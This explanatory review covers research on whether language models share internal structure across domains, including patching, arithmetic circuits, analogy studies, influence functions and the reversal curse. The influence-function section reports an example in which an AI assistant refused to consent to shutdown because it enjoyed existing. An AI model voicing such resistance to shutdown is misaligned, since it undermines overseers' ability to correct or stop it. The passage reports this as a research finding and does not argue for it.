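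Their theory also covers reasoning in two steps. A network that has learned that A leads to B and that B leads to C may fail to connect A with C, because it learned B as an answer in one fact and as an input in the other, and the vectors for the two need not be related. Xu and colleagues solved this by adding training examples in which B leads to B. GPT-2 made 99.7% of the two-step connections with these examples and none without them. By the same logic, a model could learn that a compost heap is a chain reaction and that chain reactions can have a critical size, yet fail to conclude that a compost heap can have one.

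Minegishi and colleagues' networks learned composition easily, which seems to conflict with this result. But their training data included many examples of composed facts, from which the networks could learn how to combine relations, whereas Xu and colleagues' network was trained only on the separate steps.

### Whether a shortage of space caused the sharing

Of these networks, Hinton's from 1986 is the most likely to have shared structure because it lacked the capacity to memorize its training answers. It had 576 connections between its layers, and the answers to its 100 training questions contain a little under 500 bits. Researchers have measured capacities of 0.8 to 4 bits per weight in other small networks, which would give Hinton's network a capacity of roughly 450 to 2,300 bits. It may therefore have had too little capacity, but only if the lowest estimate applies.

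The layers of six units did not force the network to share structure either. Six on-off units have 64 possible patterns, enough to give each of the 24 people their own arbitrary pattern. Hinton also added weight decay to make the weights easier to interpret. Without it, the network had needed only 573 passes to fit the training questions, but he did not report whether that version shared as much structure or did as well on the test questions.

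Minegishi and colleagues' network had far more capacity than it needed to store the answers in its training data. The training data contain fewer than 2,000 facts under the stated defaults. Each answer is one of 20 entities and takes about 4.3 bits to specify, so all the answers take under 9,000 bits. The transformer's single layer has roughly 200,000 weights, not counting the vectors for the symbols. Even at 0.8 bits per weight, this layer could store all the answers more than 15 times over.

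If a shortage of space had caused the sharing, adding entities should have encouraged it, since the network would have had more to store. Instead, the network took longer to learn the correspondences. Narrowing the vectors to 64 numbers should also have helped, but it almost always prevented success. The difficulty with vectors of 512 numbers fits Hinton's explanation better, because a wider network is less likely to run short of space, but by this estimate networks of every width had ample room.

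The network could align the two sets in the default runs, which used no weight decay and so put no explicit pressure on it to keep its weights small. Moderate weight decay made it learn faster, while a large amount prevented analogy but not composition. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that shrinking the weights cannot explain the results by itself. This agrees with Song and Ye's results on grokking, where networks also generalised despite having spare capacity.

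Xu and colleagues' proof even requires long vectors, whose length must grow at least with the square of the number of pairs, such as chair and sofa. The vectors for a pair become similar because both things require the same answer, and training pulls both vectors towards it. Saxe and colleagues' theory gives a related explanation, that a network learns a shared pattern early because this reduces many errors at once.

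Networks can share structure without being short of space, so large models might do so even if the storage claim in Hinton's argument is false. But then the small number of connections in a language model is not evidence that it shares structure. These explanations depend on the domains having something in common that appears in the training data, such as a relationship unit, a label or an answer. None of the experiments tested whether a network would align two domains whose matching relations had entirely different names.

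A direct test of Hinton's reason would be to train a network of fixed size on more and more domains with the same structure until it could no longer store them separately. Minegishi and colleagues came close to this when they divided 100 entities into two, four or five matching sets. The network learned the missing correspondences fastest with five sets, which they attribute to each set being smaller, with 20 entities compared with 50 when there were two sets. Hinton might also expect this result if a structure becomes more useful when more domains share it.

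## Shared structure inside trained language models

The small networks learned from domains that researchers had designed to have matching structures. A large language model learns from text that nobody has arranged this way, and it has billions of weights that it could use to represent different subjects separately. Researchers examine the model's internal activity while it processes text to find out whether it uses the same parts for different subjects, and what they can conclude depends on the method they use.

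### Probes, features and patches

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. For example, a researcher could collect a model's twentieth-layer vectors for many passages, half about runaway processes and half about steady ones, and train the probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new passages, the vectors contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of passage, in an easily readable form. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies runaway processes, such as alarming words.

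A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to something recognisable, such as French text or a number ending in 6. Single neurons are seldom good features because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to reproduce the model's activity with a much larger set of units, of which only a few are active at once. They read the passages that activate a unit and use their own judgement to label it. If a unit responds to two subjects, the model represents them partly in the same way, but this does not show what the overlap contributes to its answers.

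Activation patching tests whether the activity of a model's component affects its answer. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, stores a component's activity, and inserts it in the same place while the model processes another prompt. If the answer changes as predicted, the component carries information that the model uses. The model may still have other ways to reach the same answer. The evidence is weaker if the researcher has to amplify the inserted activity far beyond its normal strength.

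All these methods examine activity, while Hinton's argument is about weights. The two are connected because a neuron uses the same weights whichever subject activates it. If the same neurons perform the same computation for two subjects, the model has stored the weights for that computation only once.

### Arithmetic with word vectors

The best-known early evidence of a shared code for relations came from word vectors. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported in 2013 that, in a network trained to predict words, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a vector very close to the one for "queen". The vector from "man" to "woman" thus seemed to link other pairs too, much as a single vector took every symbol to its counterpart in Minegishi and colleagues' network.

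Later work made the result look less impressive. The usual scoring method excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. Linzen pointed out in 2016 that without this rule, the nearest word is often one of those three, such as "king" itself. In the same year, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka tested a wider range of relations and found that the method worked much better for grammatical ones, such as plurals, than for others, such as synonyms. Even the successful analogies are much simpler than the one between the compost heap and the bomb, since each involves one relation between words of similar kinds.

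### The same meaning in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Anthropic released this small commercial model in October 2024. They trained a replacement network with 30 million features to imitate part of the model, and traced which features activated which others on the way to an answer. They then tested these paths by changing the features' activity in Claude itself. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes.

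In one example, researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features that seemed to represent parts of the problem independently of language. Twenty of these were active on all three prompts, but only ten were among the most influential on all three.

Lindsey and colleagues found stronger evidence by patching features. When they suppressed the features for "opposite" and inserted features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. When they replaced the features for "small" with English features for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. The synonym features had to be about four times as active as normal before they changed the answer.

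"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" compares paragraphs on many topics with their translations and measures what share of the features active in either version were active in both. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. If models shared features because they were short of space, the larger model should have less overlap, all else being equal, because it has more room to store languages separately.

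The small-network experiments left open whether a network would align two domains whose relations have different names. A large model can do this across languages, even when words share no characters, as with "small" and its Chinese equivalent. But those two words mean the same thing, whereas a compost heap and a bomb are different things that behave alike. Models can also learn many of the correspondences between languages directly from dictionaries and translations on the web.

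Another of their examples is closer to an analogy. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", partly by first activating features for Texas. Replacing these with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento". The model therefore applies the same "capital of" step to both states, which is a near analogy. When Lindsey and colleagues used features for places that were not US states, they sometimes had to insert the features more strongly, and they suggest that such places fit less naturally into the mechanism.

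### One addition, many kinds of text

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 to get 95 by combining two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum as about 92. The other uses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which favours answers ending in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues found the same last-digit feature active in text unrelated to arithmetic exercises. In a table of astronomical measurements, earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that one starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. The feature also responded to a table of steadily rising costs, and to a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That journal began in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

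To predict that year, the model combined five kinds of feature it also uses for plain addition problems with others that represent when the journal began. This resembles the code Hinton describes, which stores the common pattern only once.

Astronomy and academic citations are about as unrelated as gardening and nuclear weapons, but they share something much simpler than a chain reaction. All the texts contain digits, and the feature encodes a single fact about digits, that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. A chain reaction is a system of relations, and texts about compost and bombs have no common notation for it.

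Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found shared structure that does not depend on digits. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle and might have found the answer by moving six steps around it.

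They showed this by patching activity between tasks. Inserting the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into any question about months should produce February, and this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without patching. For weekdays and hours, the method worked at least 40% of the time. In the other direction, inserting activity from a months question into an addition problem never made the model answer with a month. It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

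The same 28 neurons in one layer do the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They fall into groups, each of which tracks the sum on a repeating scale. On the scale with a period of ten, 4 and 14 have the same position, and longer scales help to tell them apart. The model reuses its scales for ordinary decimal numbers when it adds months, although a period of twelve would seem more natural.

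This is strong evidence that one mechanism can serve several domains. It also shows that probes can mislead, because the circle of months is easy to find in the model's vectors but plays no part in this addition. The sharing has limits. Llama-3.1-8B is poor at explicit arithmetic modulo 12, which suggests that the step from 14 to February is specific to the calendar rather than part of a general ability to count in cycles. The training text also states the correspondence between months and numbers many times, because people number the months in dates.

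### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that four open models, including Llama3-8B, do arithmetic without a general algorithm like the column addition that children learn. One might expect a model to use such an algorithm if it had compressed arithmetic fully. The researchers replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity from a different problem, to see which components affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to solve most problems.

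Each of these neurons tends to follow a narrow rule. One is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder. For 226 − 68, many of these rules combine to give 158 the highest score, though no single rule determines the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

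To check that the rules matter, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The researchers also tracked the rules through the training of Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from different stages. The rules accumulated gradually and, unlike in grokking, a general algorithm never replaced them.

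For each of the four arithmetic operations, about 45% of the important neurons were not important for any other operation. Subtraction undoes addition, so a very compact code might have shared more neurons between them. However, Llama3-8B reads any whole number up to 1,000 as one token, which makes it hard for the model to work digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that read single digits might behave differently, and that the study's categories reflect patterns people can recognise.

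Narrow rules can still apply to many subjects. Claude's last-digit feature, for example, works for astronomy as well as citations. The later result on Llama-3.1-8B also makes its arithmetic look more orderly than the word "bag" implies, because the 28 neurons form groups with distinct functions. Models may therefore share structure between subjects without having found the shortest description of it. In Hinton's example, a model could have several partial rules about heat, neutrons and growth, some of them shared, without a unified representation of a chain reaction.

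### Fractured representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that even this much sharing may often be missing. They suggest that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if a model has separate mechanisms for what should be one concept, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if changing one ability interferes with others that should be independent.

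Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. Such a network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. On a website called Picbreeder, people bred these networks by choosing the pictures they liked, and one line of descent led to a nearly symmetrical skull. The researchers rewrote that network as ordinary layers, gave it new random weights and trained it with gradient descent to draw the same skull.

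The two networks produce skull pictures that look identical, but they work differently. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and both sides of the skull depend on the same neurons. In the trained network, the two sides do not become symmetrical until the output layer. Changing single weights in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth wider or make the skull wink, while changes in the trained network distorted the picture.

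Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning explains much of this. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull were symmetrical before they looked like faces, whereas gradient descent fitted the finished picture directly. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so they suspect it may develop makeshift arithmetic that it uses only for calculus. Xu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since their networks reached the right conclusions when they learned all the premises together and failed when they learned a similarity last.

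A network trained on one picture also differs greatly from a language model. It never sees a second skull, so it gains little from learning that skulls are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues propose training a network on many skulls to see whether it eventually unifies them, and they acknowledge that more data might have this effect on large models. More data might also only add more separate pieces.

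Their evidence about language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but always answered ten when adding three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. GPT-4o, tested in April 2025, could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. Such failures are consistent with the model using separate mechanisms for the two cases, but a single mechanism would also fail in one case if it received poor input there.

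Good behaviour does not show whether a model has shared structure inside either, because the two skull networks also behave identically. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two networks can agree on all ordinary data and still respond differently when someone intervenes on them. Telling such networks apart requires experiments on their internals.

Patching in Llama-3.1-8B has given evidence against fracture for small sums, because the same neurons add numbers, months and hours. Kumar and colleagues cite Claude's two-path addition as a sign of fracture, but the study that found those two paths also found part of that machinery active in several unrelated kinds of text. Neither result refutes their broader worry, because they expect fracture to do most damage where training data are sparse. Web text contains many dates and times, but far fewer passages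 that connect compost with bombs.

### Relations between words and between stories

Addition shows that models can share machinery between subjects, but it does not show that they match systems of relations. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied analogy directly, starting with four-term problems such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". They excluded problems that a model could solve without the first pair, or for which it did not know the relevant facts. For each model, they then sampled 500 of the remaining problems that it solved and 500 that it did not.

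They first prevented the last position in the prompt from receiving information directly from earlier words. Cutting it off from *Persuasion* made little difference, but cutting it off from "Jane Austen" or *1984* in the middle and upper layers often changed the answer. This suggests that, by those layers, the position of "Jane Austen" already holds the necessary information about the first pair.

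To see what a vector contained, the researchers inserted it into a second prompt that led the model to name a relation or describe the author or book. In the middle and upper layers, the vectors usually contained facts about the author or the book whether or not the model answered correctly. The relation "author of" was much easier to recover when the model answered correctly.

Lee and colleagues ran two further experiments on the failed problems. In the first, they kept the second half of each problem but replaced the first pair with one from a solved problem with the same relation. This corrected up to 38.4% of the answers. In the second, on the problems still answered incorrectly, they patched the vector for the second term, such as "Jane Austen", into the position of the word "as".

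| Share of failures corrected | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| By patching, among those still wrong | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| By the two steps together | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

The patching results suggest that a model can extract a relation and still fail to apply it to a new case. People mostly struggle to extract the relation and find the rest fairly easy. The gains may somewhat overstate the benefit of patching, because Lee and colleagues report the best combination of layers for each model and tested only three relations: author, composer and official language. All three produce near analogies, such as those between two books or two countries.

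Their experiments with stories come closer to far analogies. Each problem has a source story, a target story with the same underlying pattern but few of the same words, and a distractor that shares many nouns with the source. A probe on Qwen2.5-14B told analogous pairs from distractor pairs with an average accuracy of 82.9% in layers 20 to 30, compared with 50% for guessing.

Lee and colleagues also measured how well two stories line up inside the model. At each layer, they looked for pairs of tokens, one from each story, that were each other's closest match. The alignment score is

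number of mutual best matches / number of tokens in the shorter story

If the shorter story has 40 tokens and 10 of them have mutual matches, the score is 0.25. When the model chose the right story, the source lined up better with the target than with the distractor, most clearly in the middle layers. When it chose the wrong story, the source lined up better with the distractor in most layers. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs".

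Those matches look like the pairings that Gentner's theory requires, but the score compares only individual words, not the relations between them. Water and air could match because both flow. The experiment also didn't alter the alignment to see whether the choice of story changed. As with the Gemma 2 result, both structures are in the model's input, so the alignment may form during processing rather than already exist in the weights.

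### What probes find and prompts do not

A model might encode an analogy without using it when asked. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig et al., 2026) looked for such cases by comparing probes with prompts in Llama 3 models. The tasks were to find stories that illustrate the same proverb and to find parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened". Both required ranking candidates by how well they matched a given passage, with a score of 1 if all the true matches came first.

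| Method | Parallel phrases | Stories with the same proverb |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the passages | 0.98 | – |
| Trained probe on Llama's vectors | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Similarity of Llama's vectors, without training | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Prompting the smallest Llama model | 0.18 | 0.35 |

For the sermons, the probe did about five times as well as the prompt. McGovern and colleagues take this to mean that the model encodes rhetorical structure but cannot access it when following instructions. However, parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a method that used only the distance between them did better than the probe. Adding the model's vectors to that method barely improved its score.

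The comparison also gave the probe an advantage. Its vectors came from the model as it processed the whole sermon, so they could reflect each phrase's position. McGovern and colleagues shuffled the candidates in the prompts to remove this clue. The large gap may therefore have little to do with hidden knowledge of rhetoric.

The proverb stories are the better test of analogy because some of the matching pairs have little in common on the surface. Probing did no better than prompting on these stories. When prompted, the smallest Llama model ranked a true match above a false one only 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. A failed probe does not rule out that the information exists in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to detect. Much larger commercial models ranked the stories far better, but their developers do not release the weights, so outside researchers cannot probe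 them for the cause.

### Looking for runaway feedback

Hinton's example could be tested directly by looking for a feature that responds to runaway feedback in fission, epidemics and bank runs alike. A limited search of research papers found no report of such a feature. Public catalogues of features may contain one under another label.

The experiment would need passages about runaway processes in several domains, each paired with a control that uses nearly the same vocabulary but describes a process without feedback. It could pair fission with radioactive decay, an epidemic with food poisoning from a single meal, and a bank run with customers withdrawing holiday money. The passages would have to avoid "chain reaction", "exponential" and "contagion", because writers use these words in more than one of the domains. Further controls should include steady growth, such as a tank filling from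 a tap, and disasters without feedback. Otherwise, a feature that responds to any danger or any increase would pass the test.

Researchers would then look for features that respond to the runaway passages but not to the controls. Some features would pass by luck. Suppose there were 30 million, as in the study of Claude, and each responded at random to half of all passages. With ten runaway passages and ten controls, a given feature would have a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of sorting all twenty correctly. About 29 features would pass without representing feedback. Researchers should therefore search with only some of the domains, such as fission and epidemics, and keep bank runs and compost heaps for testing the features they find.

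A search for shared structure should also cover groups of features. According to *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026), related ideas are often spread over several neighbouring features, so a model could represent feedback without having a single feature for it. If a probe trained to detect feedback in fission and epidemics also worked on compost, it would help to identify such a spread-out representation.

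In the last step, patching, researchers could copy the candidate activity from a passage about fission into one about a compost heap that stops just before the next temperature reading. If the model has a common code for feedback, this should raise the probability of words that describe faster and faster heating. Suppressing the activity should have the opposite effect in every domain, while leaving the model's grammar and knowledge of unrelated facts intact.

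A positive result would support the claim that the model uses shared structure for an analogy between distant domains. It would not show that limited capacity caused this sharing, because the model could have learned it from texts that describe all these processes as positive feedback. If the activity had an effect within each domain but not when moved to another, the model would probably be handling compost heaps and bombs separately, even if it explained the analogy well in conversation.

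## Whether learning in one domain carries over to another

If the transfer claim is right, a model that uses the same code for compost heaps and bombs should answer questions about one better after learning about the other. A fair test must measure knowledge stored in the model's weights rather than its use of cases supplied in the prompt.

Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from facts that appeared separately in the model's training data and are not in the prompt. Suppose one training document explains that a compost heap speeds up its own heating, and another that self-accelerating processes often have a critical size. A model reasons out of context if it combines these facts to conclude that heaps may have a critical size, without either document in its prompt. Xu and colleagues' small networks did something similar with facts about chairs and sofas, provided that they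 learned the facts in a suitable order.

### Conclusions that no single document states

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this ability. They gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the distance or direction to a known city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single statement revealed the location. They also added noise to the distances so that the model could not just match them with figures it had memorised.

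A few distances together are enough to locate a city. After training, the model could often say which city City 50337 was, what country it was in, and what people eat there, without examples in the prompt or written-out reasoning. Across ten training runs, it consistently did better than a baseline that measured how often it gave the same answers when asked about the wrong code name.

In another task, the training data showed GPT-3.5 only inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed functions. One function divided its input by three and rounded down, so it returned 6 for 19. The model could define many of the functions in words or code and work out their inverses, although the training data contained no questions of either kind. It failed to learn some of the functions at all. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where the researchers compared them.

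GPT-3.5 did better after training on the examples than when it was given up to 200 of them in its prompt and not allowed to reason in writing. Treutlein and colleagues infer that the model probably worked out the hidden facts during training rather than by recalling the examples when asked.

The function task comes closer to Hinton's account than the city task does. In the city task, the model had to recognise that City 50337 and Paris were the same thing. Dividing by three and rounding down is a pattern that covers many cases, and once the model had recognised the pattern, it could use what it already knew about inverses. This is a small example of applying a known schema to new data. But the model had about 5,000 examples of each function, all with the same label and in Python notation, whereas facts about compost in web text aren't labelled as instances of a pattern that also covers bombs.

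### Tracing an answer back to the training text

Treutlein and colleagues controlled only the last stage of training. To study what a model learned from the text it was first trained on, researchers can estimate how much each document contributed to an answer. Measuring this exactly would mean adding or removing the document and retraining the model, which would take far too much computation, so researchers use influence functions to approximate the result.

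Let θ stand for all the weights, and suppose that training has minimised the average loss over N documents, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a document. Adding a document z with a small extra importance ε shifts the best weights by about

shift in θ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) gives how the loss on document z changes as each weight increases. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the total loss curves. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H keeps the shift in the weights small in directions where it would worsen predictions for other documents. The document's influence on an answer is how much this shift changes the answer's probability. Setting ε to 1/N corresponds to adding one copy of the document.

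Suppose a model has a single weight, which is its prediction, and is trained with squared error on the numbers 2, 4 and 6. The weight settles at their average, 4. If we add the number 10, the formula gives a shift of 6/3 = 2, while retraining moves the weight to the new average, 5.5, a shift of 1.5. With 1,000 training numbers, the two shifts would be almost identical.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated H in a way that made the calculation possible for models with up to 52 billion weights. For each answer, they searched at least 10 million passages from the training data. The most influential passages for the largest model were related to the answer in meaning, while those for a model with 810 million weights often just contained the same words.

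One question was how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. An influential passage for the small model's answer came from a lawsuit about the clips that hold up a lift, while the two most influential passages for the large model's answer were a solution to a trigonometry problem and a calculation of an average number of friends. English passages had almost no influence on the smallest model's answers to questions in Korean or Turkish, but their influence grew with model size.

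In another example, where the domains are further apart, an AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down, explaining that it enjoyed living and learning. For the largest model, the most influential passages included a scene from a novel about the spaceship computer Hal and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Both the man and the computer want to go on existing, though the passages share little vocabulary.

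This suggests that training on stories about people can affect what a model writes about machines. But a shared wish is much simpler than a system of causes like the one that links the heap to the bomb, and it was the researchers who identified the wish as the common theme. The influence was also spread over many passages, so each contributed little.

The trend with size fits Hinton's expectation that larger models will see more analogies. But a shortage of space is a poor explanation for the trend, as it was for the larger overlap between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

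### Procedures that help with new numbers

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to test whether models learn general procedures. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The mathematical questions involved tasks such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving an equation for x.

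A document that teaches a procedure should help with every question that requires it. Ruis and colleagues therefore compared the influence scores of all 5 million documents across pairs of questions. The scores were correlated for many pairs from the same mathematical task, but not for most pairs of factual questions. They were also mostly uncorrelated for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. The layout of the steps explained some of the correlation, and the procedure explained most of it.

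Documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in formulas or code, were among the 100 most influential for all 20 slope questions in the larger model and for 16 in the smaller one. Documents that contained the answer were much rarer. In the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7% of the mathematical ones. In the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

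The models seem to have learned a procedure from some examples and applied it to others, which is transfer between similar cases. Pairs of questions from different mathematical tasks mostly showed no correlation. This is striking because calculating a slope, which takes two subtractions and a division, has much in common with calculating (7 − 4) × 7. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence covers only learning within a task.

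Code is a possible exception. It was over-represented among the influential documents for all three tasks, but also among the documents that made the correct answers less likely. Text from the question-and-answer network StackExchange appeared near the top of the rankings about ten times as often as chance would predict. Ruis and colleagues ask whether models can learn several tasks at once from such data.

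Researchers disagree about how far to trust these rankings. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to errors in approximating H, uncertainty about whether training has converged, and the fact that a change in weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour. But when Ruis and colleagues removed influential documents from a small training set and retrained a model, its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

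Influence functions estimate the effect of small changes around the final weights, so Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss large reorganisations during training. This limit bears directly on Hinton's argument, because the method could overlook a model merging its separate knowledge of two subjects into one code.

### Facts that work in only one direction

A model can also fail to connect two facts that are much more closely related than the two sides of any analogy. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts about invented celebrities. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that some of these facts always appeared with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington directed the film 'A Journey Through Time'", while others always appeared with the description first. When Berglund and colleagues gave a model a description that had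 always come after the name, the right name was no more probable than a random one.

Grosse and colleagues found the same weakness by a different method. They measured the influence of made-up sentences on the statement that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Sentences that put the office before the name had a strong influence, even when reworded. When the name came first, the influence was much weaker, and it stayed the same when they deleted everything about the office, so it came from the name alone.

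The effect extends to translation. A passage with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on a translation from English into Mandarin. Putting the Mandarin first reduced this to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin sentences alone.

Having to learn name-to-description and description-to-name separately counts against the idea that models store knowledge by its structure, because a compact store would need only one entry for both directions. Matching 1,000 names with 1,000 descriptions takes log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits, and the same record can be read either way. A model that learns each direction separately uses those bits twice. If it misses a saving this simple, it is harder to believe that the need to save space leads it to the structure that compost heaps and bombs share.

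Hinton's defenders could answer that predicting the training text never required the reverse. A model that only has to predict "A is B" doesn't waste space if it can't produce A from B. This is a fair answer, but it implies that the model compresses its predictions, which may not include everything that follows from the facts. Analogies could be limited in the same way. A model could continue a passage about compost with a comparison to bombs but never mention compost in a passage about bombs.

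Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say that the curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law: a few things appear very often in text and most appear rarely, so a rare fact may appear in only one order.

Grosse and colleagues suggest a cause inside the network. Its lower layers represent the words it has already read, and its upper layers work out the details of the next word. Learning to produce "Zorald Pfaff" as an answer therefore changes different weights from learning what follows that name. Xu and colleagues' networks had a related problem with two-step reasoning.

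The training task matters too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text using the words on both sides. GLM scored about 80% on one reversal test, while Llama scored 0%. Further training with a new method called BICO raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

Golovneva and colleagues instead trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names and other chosen phrases kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. However, the method works by giving the model practice in the missing direction, so its success does not mean the model stores each fact once and uses it both ways.

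### A network that predicts orbits

Newton's law of gravity is perhaps the best-known example of one structure behind many phenomena. Kepler had described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton's law explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that had nothing to do with planets. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that can predict orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

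Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position of each planet. It predicted very well in solar systems that were not in its training data, with a squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than if it had guessed that each planet would stay where it was.

To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues measured how it generalised from a few examples of a new task. By Newton's laws, an orbit's future depends on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. They made up 100 simple quantities that depend only on the state and trained a separate copy of the network on 100 examples of each. A network that relies on the state should give similar answers for orbits in similar states. This one often gave similar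 answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

They also trained the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet,

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on about 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on its predictions. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies.

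| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three do not include the distance. When the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true state and repeated the procedure, they recovered the correct law in all five samples.

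### What the orbit study can prove

Vafa and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that the network behaves as if it made up a different law for each sample. According to the paper's appendix, each sample, or "galaxy", was 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, and a single network made all the predictions. The differences between the formulas therefore probably come from fitting short formulas to predictions that follow no simple law. The result is weak evidence that the network contains five laws of its own, though it is good evidence that the network's force predictions do not obey Newton's law.

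A physicist might also object that the orbits do not contain all the information needed, because a planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, whereas the force on it does. Vafa and colleagues partly address this by giving the network the true force at two points on every test orbit, so that only the distance changes from there. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals their masses. The formula for its predictions was F ∝ m₁/e^r, which at least falls with distance but is still not Newton's law.

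The comparison with the simpler method is somewhat unfair, because that method received the masses and distances directly, whereas the transformer had to find those variables itself. The simpler method's success shows that the examples were sufficient for a learner that already had the right variables.

A more basic reply is that the network didn't need a law of gravity, because its planets all moved in exact ellipses and Kepler's geometry was enough to predict them. By the description-length argument, a general law is worth storing when it covers many different things. Newton's law covers tides and falling apples as well as planets, but the network wasn't trained on tides or apples. The experiment therefore tests whether good prediction in one domain leads to the underlying law, and leaves open whether training on several domains would.

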